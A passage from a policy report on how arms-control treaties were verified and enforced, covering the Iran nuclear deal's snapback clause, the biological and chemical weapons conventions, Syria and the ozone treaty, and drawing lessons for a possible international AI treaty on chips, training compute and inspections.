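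Snapback also had flaws that anyone copying it would need to fix. The state alleging a breach decided whether the breach was significant. All the sanctions returned together, which made the clause useless against minor cheating. The accusing states could use it only once. Iran also stated in advance that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop honouring the deal.

In 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the snapback clause to restore UN sanctions on Iran. It argued that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal named it as a participant, which gave it a permanent right to use the clause. Nearly all the other Council members disagreed and did not treat the sanctions as restored. The clause prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it didn't resolve the dispute over who could invoke it.

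### The strikes and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. In twelve days, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Lawyers dispute whether the strikes were legal.

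Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, according to *Closed Consultations on the Invocation of the "Snapback" Mechanism* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. Britain said the three had offered to delay the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. On 19 September a Council resolution to keep the sanctions off failed without a veto, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The old resolutions came back into effect on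 the evening of 27 September, New York time.

Russia and China reject this result. According to UN News (2025), Russia argued at the Council that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves by imposing sanctions on Iran. The resolution's wording favours the Europeans on procedure, because it only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, and a notification from one participant is enough to start the 30 days. The wording is less helpful on the second charge, because it doesn't specify whether a state that has broken the deal may accuse another of doing so.

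Russia also argued in a Council debate in March 2026, according to the UN transcript, that the resolution had expired in October 2025 and that the older sanctions had lost their force ten years earlier. But under paragraph 9, the resolution does not expire if the sanctions have already returned, so the argument works only if the snapback was invalid. The European reading seems better, though no court has ruled on it.

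Winning the legal argument has had limited practical value. A Council committee is supposed to oversee the sanctions with the help of a panel of experts, and its members decide by consensus. Almost a year after the snapback, the committee had no chair and no panel, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). In March 2026 the Council voted 11 to 2, with Russia and China opposed, to discuss the committee's work (The Express Tribune, 2026), but a majority vote could not appoint a chair. Russia's ambassador said in September that his country would not allow the sanctions to return under any circumstances.

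Snapback thus made it impossible to veto the return of UN sanctions, but governments still have to enforce them through their own ports, banks and customs officers. Western governments are doing so, while China, the main buyer of Iran's oil, regards the sanctions as void.

### What inspectors could see in late 2026

Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how to resume inspections. Iran withdrew from the agreement in November, after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding its cooperation, as Security Council Report noted. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and nuclear facilities were among the sites hit, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A memorandum between the United States and Iran that June raised hopes that inspectors would return. The IAEA's director general, Rafael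 Grossi, said the memorandum required Iran to admit them, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*).

By mid-November, inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the inspectors' only visits in the previous quarter had been to Bushehr, an undamaged power station that runs on Russian fuel. The IAEA did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

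The biggest gap is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors have been unable to verify since the bombing began in June 2025. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. That fits Grossi's warning, quoted in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, so inspectors had missed about 17 checks.

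Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. The concern is real, even though Iran has an obvious interest in raising it and hid nuclear sites long before anyone bombed them. If a state tells inspectors where a plant is, an enemy's air force may find out too, and other governments will have noticed that inspection did not protect Iran.

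The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left inspectors unable to monitor the uranium it had already enriched. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on where the 440.9 kg is now. If it is under rubble, the attackers gained time, but if Iran moved it to a hidden site, the strikes made the most dangerous part of the programme harder to monitor.

### Which states stopped, and why

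In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. About thirty states have explored building a bomb, though researchers' counts vary with the definition. Ten succeeded, and one, South Africa, dismantled its weapons before joining the NPT in 1991. Only North Korea has joined the treaty and then built a bomb.

Those numbers make inspection look more effective than it was, because many countries that joined did not want nuclear weapons, and some, such as Sweden, had already lost interest. The Board's findings of non-compliance show more directly what happened to states that broke the rules.

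| State and year of first finding | How the violation came to light | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Searches after its defeat in war | Inspectors dismantled it |
| Romania, 1992 | Disclosure by a new government | It ended with the old regime |
| North Korea, 1993 | IAEA samples and American satellite photographs | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya, 2004 | Libya's own disclosure after secret talks with Britain and the United States | Libya gave it up |
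| Iran, 2005 | An opposition group's disclosure | Unresolved |
| Syria, 2011 | Israeli and American intelligence | Israel bombed the reactor in 2007 |

North Korea's was the only violation that routine checks of a declaration did much to expose. The checks still make cheating harder. Diverting material from a plant full of seals and cameras is risky, so a cheater usually has to build a second, hidden supply chain, which is slow and expensive and gives defectors and spies more to find. Safeguards also allowed neighbours to trust each other. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other and to the IAEA in the early 1990s after years of suspicion.

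Alliances explain several of the other cases better. In the 1970s South Korea dropped a plan to acquire plutonium technology after the United States, which it relied on for its defence, threatened to reconsider their relationship. Taiwan twice gave in to American pressure, the second time after a senior nuclear scientist who had been working for the CIA defected in 1988. Japan and Germany could have built bombs but have relied on American protection. If caught, these countries risked losing protection they depended on, and the United States could withdraw it without asking the Security Council.

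Force has a mixed record of stopping nuclear programmes. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Iraq responded to Israel's 1981 attack on its reactor by expanding its secret enrichment work, and ending the programme took a war and years of intrusive inspection.

### An "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he was open to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

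The comparison works best for advanced AI chips. Few companies can make them, just as few plants can enrich uranium. Training a leading model takes large numbers of these chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. States could declare the chips, and inspectors could count them as they count fuel rods. The Iraqi case suggests that inspectors would need the right to look for undeclared data centres from the start.

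Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant with 8 kg less, but copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The copy fits on a few storage drives, which makes it easy to hide.

The limits would also be harder to set. The amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and has changed little since 1945, while the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as methods improve, so a treaty that capped training runs in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) would need regular revision. Inspectors can find traces of highly enriched uranium on a wall years after the work stopped, but a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that ran a chatbot, unless its activity was recorded.

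The greatest difference from the NPT is that an AI treaty would have to restrain the United States and China above all, and either could veto sanctions against itself. The NPT mainly restrains states without a veto, and the states with one enforce it. A clause like snapback could get around the veto, because penalties would take effect unless the Council voted to stop them, and another permanent member could veto that resolution. But snapback restored sanctions that the Council had already adopted, with Russian and Chinese votes, against a much weaker country. No such sanctions exist against a leading AI power. The United States and China would each have to agree in advance to penalties against itself, and other governments would have to be willing to apply them to one of their largest trading partners.

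## The chemical and biological weapons bans: one with inspectors, one without

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five powers keep nuclear weapons, but the bans on biological and chemical weapons apply to every party alike. An AI treaty would have to bind the strongest states too, so these bans are a closer model in that respect. Both deal with materials that hospitals, laboratories and factories need for peaceful work, but only the chemical ban has inspectors.

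| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Declarations | A yearly exchange of information, which many parties skip | Compulsory, for weapons and for relevant industry |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Only through the UN Security Council | At the request of any party |
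| Permanent staff | A handful | About 500 |

### A promise about purposes

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose because the same materials can have peaceful uses, as when a lab grows anthrax to test a vaccine. The treaty's wording also covers microbes that nobody could have engineered in 1972. But a visitor who finds anthrax in a freezer has not necessarily found a violation.

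President Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, so the United States settled for a treaty without them. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. A complaint should include "all possible evidence", according to the treaty text quoted in a United Nations (2004) background paper. The accuser therefore needs evidence before the accused country has to admit investigators, and a permanent member of the Council can veto the investigation.

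### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries. In 1973–74, after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a pharmaceutical organisation that made real vaccines and medicines as cover for work on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. By the late 1980s Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites, according to Ken Alibek, its deputy head. Estimates for the whole Soviet programme, including military institutes, go as high as about 60,000 people. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order to start.

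On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, part of the same programme but outside Biopreparat, let anthrax spores escape into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation under Article V in 1980 and was given the same explanation, which some American scientists found plausible.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, within about four kilometres, on the day of the leak. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths, whereas Swedish scientists had traced the Chernobyl cloud within hours.

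Western governments learned the scale of the programme from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they did not want to weaken him while negotiating the end of the Cold War. Their experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for producing medicines, but their hosts denied everything. Alibek, who had helped run that deception, defected to the United States the following year. Russia promised more visits in 1992, but these petered out in the mid-1990s before Western experts had entered the main military institutes. The US government maintains that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

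No government imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union for any of this. In the cheating model, the loss from being caught was close to zero, so better detection would have done little to deter cheating. The 1991 visits also suggest that a right of entry is of limited use if the hosts can refuse to hand over documents or samples.

### The protocol that failed

From 1995, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that redrafting could not save it. The United States argued that the measures would not catch a determined violator, would expose its work on defences against germ weapons, and would put its drug and biotechnology companies' trade secrets at risk. Other governments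 also had objections, but the talks could not continue without the United States.

The doubts about detection were reasonable. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that a Pentagon project had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, to test whether terrorists could do so undetected. The project may also help explain why American officials did not want inspectors to visit. Supporters of the protocol replied that it did not have to catch every small workshop. A programme as large as Biopreparat would have had to declare dozens of plants and maintain a consistent cover story at each one.

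In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on compliance, verification and other ways to strengthen the treaty, and gave it until the end of 2025. Members were still divided in August 2025. The next month President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system. The convention still has no inspectors, and its next review conference is due in 2027.

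The lack of inspectors also hurts innocent states. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) describes how a consultative meeting under Article V ended without agreement on whether the charge had merit. Russia then became the first party to file a complaint under Article VI, but only China joined it in voting for a Security Council investigation. Most governments thought the evidence showed ordinary public health work, but the convention had no body that could visit the laboratories and confirm this.

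### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans by purpose. It covers any toxic chemical unless a party holds it for a permitted use, in a type and quantity suited to that use. Chlorine, which water companies use by the tonne, is banned if held as a weapon. Negotiators added three lists of chemicals to tell inspectors where to look. The lists range from nerve agents with almost no civilian use to substances that industry makes in bulk, and they include thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas.

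Each party declares its weapons and its plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare the declarations with what they find. The American Chemical Society counted more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. By then, inspectors had visited more than 2,000 of the over 5,000 declared industrial sites, or roughly 40 per cent. The visits are cooperative, and inspectors will not visit a plant that a government leaves off its list.

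Chemical companies accepted inspection partly because their trade associations helped design it. When inspectors analyse a sample on site, they can run the instrument in a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so the rest of a company's recipe stays hidden. A commission settles disputes over leaks. The OPCW's deputy head told its members, in a speech reproduced in *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), that the secrecy rules are essential because the inspections are so intrusive.

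The treaty's greatest success is the destruction of the stockpiles that governments declared. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it held by Russia and the United States. Both countries missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. No other treaty has made the two largest military powers destroy a whole class of weapons under international supervision. But both had already decided they could do without these weapons, which were dangerous to store and of doubtful use against a well-equipped army.

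The inspectors could verify only what governments had declared. Six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The attack would have required only a few grams, an amount inspectors are not expected to find.

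### The challenge inspection

The convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any party can demand one anywhere in another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. As with snapback, the process goes ahead unless enough members act to block it.

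US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable in full.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the accused state which site the team will inspect |
| Arrival | The team lands at an agreed point of entry |
| Within 12 hours of arrival | The accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
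| Within 36 hours | The team reaches the edge of the site |
| Within 108 hours | The team goes in |
| Up to 84 hours from then | The team inspects, unless both sides agree on more time |

Inspectors may therefore have to wait five days after the warning before they can look inside the site. Much of that time is for arguing about its boundary.

Once inside, inspectors work under "managed access". Under the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the accused state must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to listed chemicals. It may also limit how many buildings inspectors can enter, while letting them choose which ones. If it holds something back, it must try to answer the inspectors' question another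 way.

The OPCW has practised the procedure, including in a trial in the United States in 2001, but no party has ever requested a real inspection. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it without asking for an inspection there.

One likely reason is that an inspection that finds nothing helps the accused. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site makes nerve agent, and that if it does, inspectors arriving after a five-day delay would find proof 40 per cent of the time. The chance of finding proof is then 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 per cent. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser should still think the site probably makes nerve agent, with a probability of (0.8 × 0.6)/0.68, or about 71 per cent. But the accused can say publicly that inspectors have cleared it.

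An accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and can expect a demand to inspect one of its own laboratories in return. The United States weakened the procedure further in 1998, when Congress let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and barred samples from leaving the country. A first request will look more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

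In April 2018, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, a research centre at Barzah, twice in 2017 and found no breach. Syria and Russia would have struggled to find the 31 votes needed to block a request. An inspection could have tested the intelligence about the sites, though it would not by itself have punished anyone for the attack.

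### Syria disarms, in part

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia helped to negotiate an alternative. Syria joined the convention on 14 September. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2013) records that the organisation's Council ordered the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons on 27 September and that the Security Council endorsed the order the same day. The Security Council also warned of sanctions or force if Syria disobeyed, but either would require a new vote.

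Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried all of it away by June 2014, during a civil war, and other countries destroyed it. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. This greatly reduced the chemical weapons that President Bashar al-Assad's forces could use, and it came about under a threat of attack.

Assad had not declared everything. His air force dropped chlorine from helicopters, and in April 2017 it used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW, which the Security Council had created in 2015 with Russian support, blamed the government for that attack and for several with chlorine. The team also blamed Islamic State for using mustard gas. Russia rejected the findings against its ally. On 24 October 2017 it vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, although the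 Council had voted 11 to 2 in favour (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*). It blocked two more attempts to extend the mandate in November, and the team had to stop work.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting to create their own Investigation and Identification Team, which could name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia could not block the team because no state has a veto in the OPCW.

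| Attack | Weapon | Whom the team blamed | Date of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marea, September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State | February 2024 |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2026 |
| Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2020 |
| Saraqeb, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2021 |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2023 |

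In a finding quoted by Al-Bab (2020), the team named the type of aircraft, the brigade, the airbase and the approximate time of the bombing for one of the Ltamenah attacks. Syria did not let the team into the country, so investigators relied on witnesses, samples, images and munition fragments. The fastest of these reports took three years.

### A finding and a small penalty

In July 2020 the OPCW's Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in the Ltamenah attacks, declare any others it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. Newsday (2026) noted that this was the first time they had punished a member in this way.

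The penalty did Assad very little harm. Syria could still attend meetings, and he depended on Russian and Iranian support far more than on a vote in The Hague. In 2023 the members also recommended limits on selling Syria certain chemicals and equipment, but left each government to apply them. The American strikes of 2017 and 2018 hurt him more, but their legal basis was doubtful. Chemical attacks became rarer after 2018, but by then Assad had also retaken most of the rebel areas, so it is hard to tell how much the strikes contributed.

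The fall of Assad in December 2024 finally opened the hidden sites. Two months later, the OPCW's director-general went to Damascus with a member of the team that Assad had kept out. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) lists more than 100 suspected sites in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. Nineteen of the 26 questions that inspectors had raised about the declaration since 2014 remained open.

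That month, inspectors working with the new government found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). The government had by then handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and inspectors had to leave for several weeks in March because of the war with Iran. Israel had bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall to keep them from militants, which made it harder to establish what had been there. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration ever to be possible.

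The OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, although Syria had not met the conditions set in 2021. The members had changed the rule the previous November to let the Council consider progress, and declared that this set no precedent. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*, points out that Syria must still declare and destroy its chemical weapons, and that criminal trials remain possible. Relaxing the rule seems sensible, because a new government that inherits a violation and opens its archives deserves some reward before it has found every shell. Without one, the next such government may not disclose what it finds.

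In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions Syria had destroyed under their supervision since 2014. The American representative told the Security Council that the bombs were empty (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In early November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). Later that month Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

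### What an AI treaty could borrow

Purpose is even harder to inspect in AI than in chemistry. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had altered a drug-discovery model to favour poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. An inspector looking at the computers might have seen nothing unusual. Like the chemical weapons ban, an AI treaty could combine a broad prohibition, which new inventions wouldn't make obsolete, with a list of what inspectors should measure. The list would have to use indirect measures of danger, such as the amount of computing used in training or a model's results on specified tests.

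AI companies guard their methods at least as closely as chemical companies do. To reassure them, software could work like the blinded instrument, checking whether a training run had exceeded a limit without showing an inspector the data or the code. But negotiators should change managed access before applying it to AI. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still examine the reactors and pipes when the computers are logged off, but logging off the computers in a data centre hides most of the evidence. Five days' warning would also be far too long, since an operator could copy a model elsewhere and wipe the records in hours. A challenge inspection for AI would need a way to preserve those records from the moment of the request.

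Small sites are a problem for inspectors in all three technologies. A finished model is much easier to hide than the data centre that trained it, so inspectors would have a better chance of stopping a dangerous model during training than of finding every copy afterwards. Insiders may be the best source of information about hidden work, as Pasechnik was, and a treaty that protects them could encourage them to come forward sooner.

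The OPCW also shows that a treaty's members can establish a breach without the Security Council if they can decide by majority vote. They would still need a penalty that matters, since losing a vote in The Hague did not make Assad give up his remaining weapons. Members of an AI treaty would need the power to withhold something that a violator could not easily replace, such as advanced chips or the machines that make them. They would also have to use that power within weeks, whereas the investigators of the Syrian attacks needed years.

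## The ozone treaty: trade penalties, aid and whether enforcement matters

The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, agreed from the start to stop trading the chemicals it limits with states that had not joined. Later they also paid poorer states to take part. Every UN member now belongs, and factories have almost stopped making the most damaging chemicals. Scholars still disagree about how much of this success the trade penalties explain.

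### How every state came to join

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. When they reach the upper atmosphere, their chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later in Montreal, governments negotiating through the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) agreed to halve CFC consumption from its 1986 level by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries from 2000 to January 1996.

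The treaty could not enter into force until at least 11 ratifying states accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so early members knew that it would bind most of the market along with them. But a country that stayed out could have kept its CFC factories and taken the business that members gave up.

The trade rules in UNEP's *Article 4* were meant to prevent this. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. They had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop buying those from non-parties. They also had to discourage sales of CFC-making technology to non-parties, and could not subsidise or insure exports of the equipment to them. In the original wording, also published by UNEP, the export ban bound only members that were developing countries, but the 1990 revision extended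 it to all members.

A country that had not joined the treaty could still avoid the trade bans if it kept to the treaty's limits and submitted data to prove it, so the bans punished countries for failing to control CFCs rather than for failing to sign.

Such a ban grows stronger as members join, because each new member raises the share of the remaining outsiders' trade that is with members. Suppose a country gains 6 from staying outside and would lose 10 if all its trading partners were members, with the loss proportional to the members' share of its trade. It does better to join once that share passes 60 per cent.

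China and India could supply their own large markets, so the trade ban threatened them less. They refused to join at first, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the substitutes. The treaty already let developing countries with low CFC use delay their limits by ten years. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

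South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, also joined in 1992, as the ban on products approached. The trade ban probably mattered more in South Korea and aid mattered more in China and India, but the two came too close together to separate their effects cleanly. By September 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

### Russia asks for more time

If a state does not comply with the treaty, that state, another party or the treaty's secretariat can bring the case to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten member states. The committee looks into the reasons and recommends a response to the annual meeting of all the parties. The parties can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

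In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned in a joint statement that they might not meet their obligations. The Soviet Union had been a major producer of CFCs, and its successors' economies were collapsing. Russia wanted more time. According to UNEP's *Decision VII/18* (1995), the committee treated the statement, and a message from the head of the Russian government, as the states reporting themselves.

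The parties did not grant Russia a new deadline. In December they asked for a detailed plan, supported foreign aid on condition that Russia cooperated, and restricted its exports of the chemicals outside the former Soviet Union. Russia objected to the restriction. As an industrial country, it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, so the aid came from the Global Environment Facility, a separate fund for environmental projects.

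Russian consumption of CFCs fell 41 per cent, from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, according to UNEP. These tonnes are weighted by how much each chemical harms ozone. Russia still produced 16,770 tonnes in 1996. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so Russia probably exported over 4,000 tonnes more than it imported. This helps to explain why the other parties were interested in its exports. Some of them gave the committee their own records of trade with Russia, as UNEP noted in a later decision, and these records served as a check on what Russia declared.

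Donors then paid Russian producers to shut down. The environmental news site edie quoted UNEP's director as saying the closures would remove half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

Russia reported its own failure and received help, which supports the view that patience works better than punishment. But the aid came with conditions, and the parties had limited Russia's exports before most of it arrived. The collapse of Russian industry also cut demand for CFCs, independently of the committee's actions. Russia broke the trade rules again in 2009 by selling 70.2 tonnes of a milder group of chemicals to a state that had not accepted the limits on them. The parties decided that no further action was necessary. Russia had by then tightened its regulations, according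 to UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27*.

### A banned gas in the air

By 2010 all countries were supposed to have stopped making CFCs for uses that release them into the air. Old foam and refrigerators would go on leaking for decades, but the leaks should have shrunk each year. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that emissions of CFC-11, one of the most important CFCs, had risen instead. Emissions averaged about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000.

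The evidence for this came from remote measuring stations, without any factory visits. The concentration of CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which pointed to a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

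Montzka and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent increase. Demolition of old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but that should have shown up first in rich countries, and American emissions had fallen. Accidental production in other chemical processes seemed too small. The most likely cause was new production that someone was hiding.

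A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of it to eastern China. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes had grown after 2012. The team used weather data to work out where the air had come from. The scientists explained in Dialogue Earth that emissions from eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before the rise. That was 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

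The measurements could trace the emissions to a region but not to a company. Investigators from a campaign group had already gone to China in 2018 and found that many foam makers were using CFC-11 illegally, as described in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Chinese authorities closed some of the illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had dropped to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise.

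The rest of the increase has no confirmed source. The Conversation (2019) pointed to gaps in the monitoring network that prevent scientists from tracing emissions from many regions. Detection was also slow, since the first paper came out more than five years after the rise began. That delay was tolerable because a few extra years of emissions postpone the ozone layer's recovery but do not prevent it.

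### Managing breaches or punishing them

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, their officials tend to follow established rules, and reconsidering whether to comply takes time they would rather spend on something else. When states do fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, because the state lacks the money, staff or control over private companies to do what it promised, or because the change takes longer than the treaty allows.

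The best evidence Chayes and Chayes take from the ozone treaty is its members' reporting record. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully met the requirement to report their yearly CFC consumption. Most of the rest were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures. Sanctions would not have supplied that expertise, so Chayes and Chayes recommend technical help, openness and discussion. They compare treaties to a motorway speed limit, which works even though the average driver slightly exceeds it.

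Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states comply because most treaties require little of them. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. The important measure is a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

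In their model of a trade deal, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish cheating by suspending the deal. The threat of a two-round suspension is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5 per cent. But as the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal, and even the threat to end it forever can protect a cut of only about 37 per cent. As in the cheating model, the punishment has to at least cancel out the cheater's gain, regardless of how much the cheating harmed others.

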